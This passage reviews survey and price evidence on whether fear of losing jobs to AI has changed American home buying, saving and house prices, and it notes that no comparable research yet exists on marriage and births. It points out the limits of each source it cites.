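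The survey question covered cars as well as homes, and job security in general rather than AI. National Mortgage Professional's *Job Security Fears Drive More U.S. Workers To Delay Or Cancel* (2026) reported a sample of 1,005 people, including 564 workers, so the margin of error for workers is about 4 percentage points. The survey shows that job insecurity can lead people to buy earlier or later, but it can't show that AI has reduced home buying.

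Fear of AI might also reduce saving. *Worker survey* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston analysis of survey data, found that the share of American workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. The worried workers were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year, although economists usually expect worried people to save more.

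If people who feared losing a job to AI did save less, some would take longer to build up a deposit even if they never lost a job. But they may have expected to save less because they were already short of money. Among people who said they could afford less than a year earlier, those who also feared losing a job to AI were twice as likely to expect to save less. The effect was also stronger among workers over 45, most of whom are past the usual age for buying a first home. The survey recorded what people expected to save, and what they actually saved might differ.

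House prices show what people have paid, but not why. Fortune (2026) reported in May that prices of luxury and cheaper homes in the San Francisco Bay Area had diverged after rising by similar amounts between 2020 and 2022. Fairweather attributed the split partly to people who had become rich from AI and partly to office workers worried that it would replace them. Prices at the lower end had fallen, which helps first-time buyers who still have jobs. Mortgage rates and people moving away could also have contributed, so the split doesn't prove that AI layoffs kept anyone from buying.

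There appears to be no comparable evidence yet on generative AI's effect on marriage and births, not even a good survey of people's plans. The closest research concerns industrial robots. In *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy linked 24 years of population records, from 1994 to 2017, to the spread of robots in different industries, and examined first marriages, births and divorces. An equally long record for generative AI, starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, would run to about 2046, although researchers could detect a delay in first marriages well before then.
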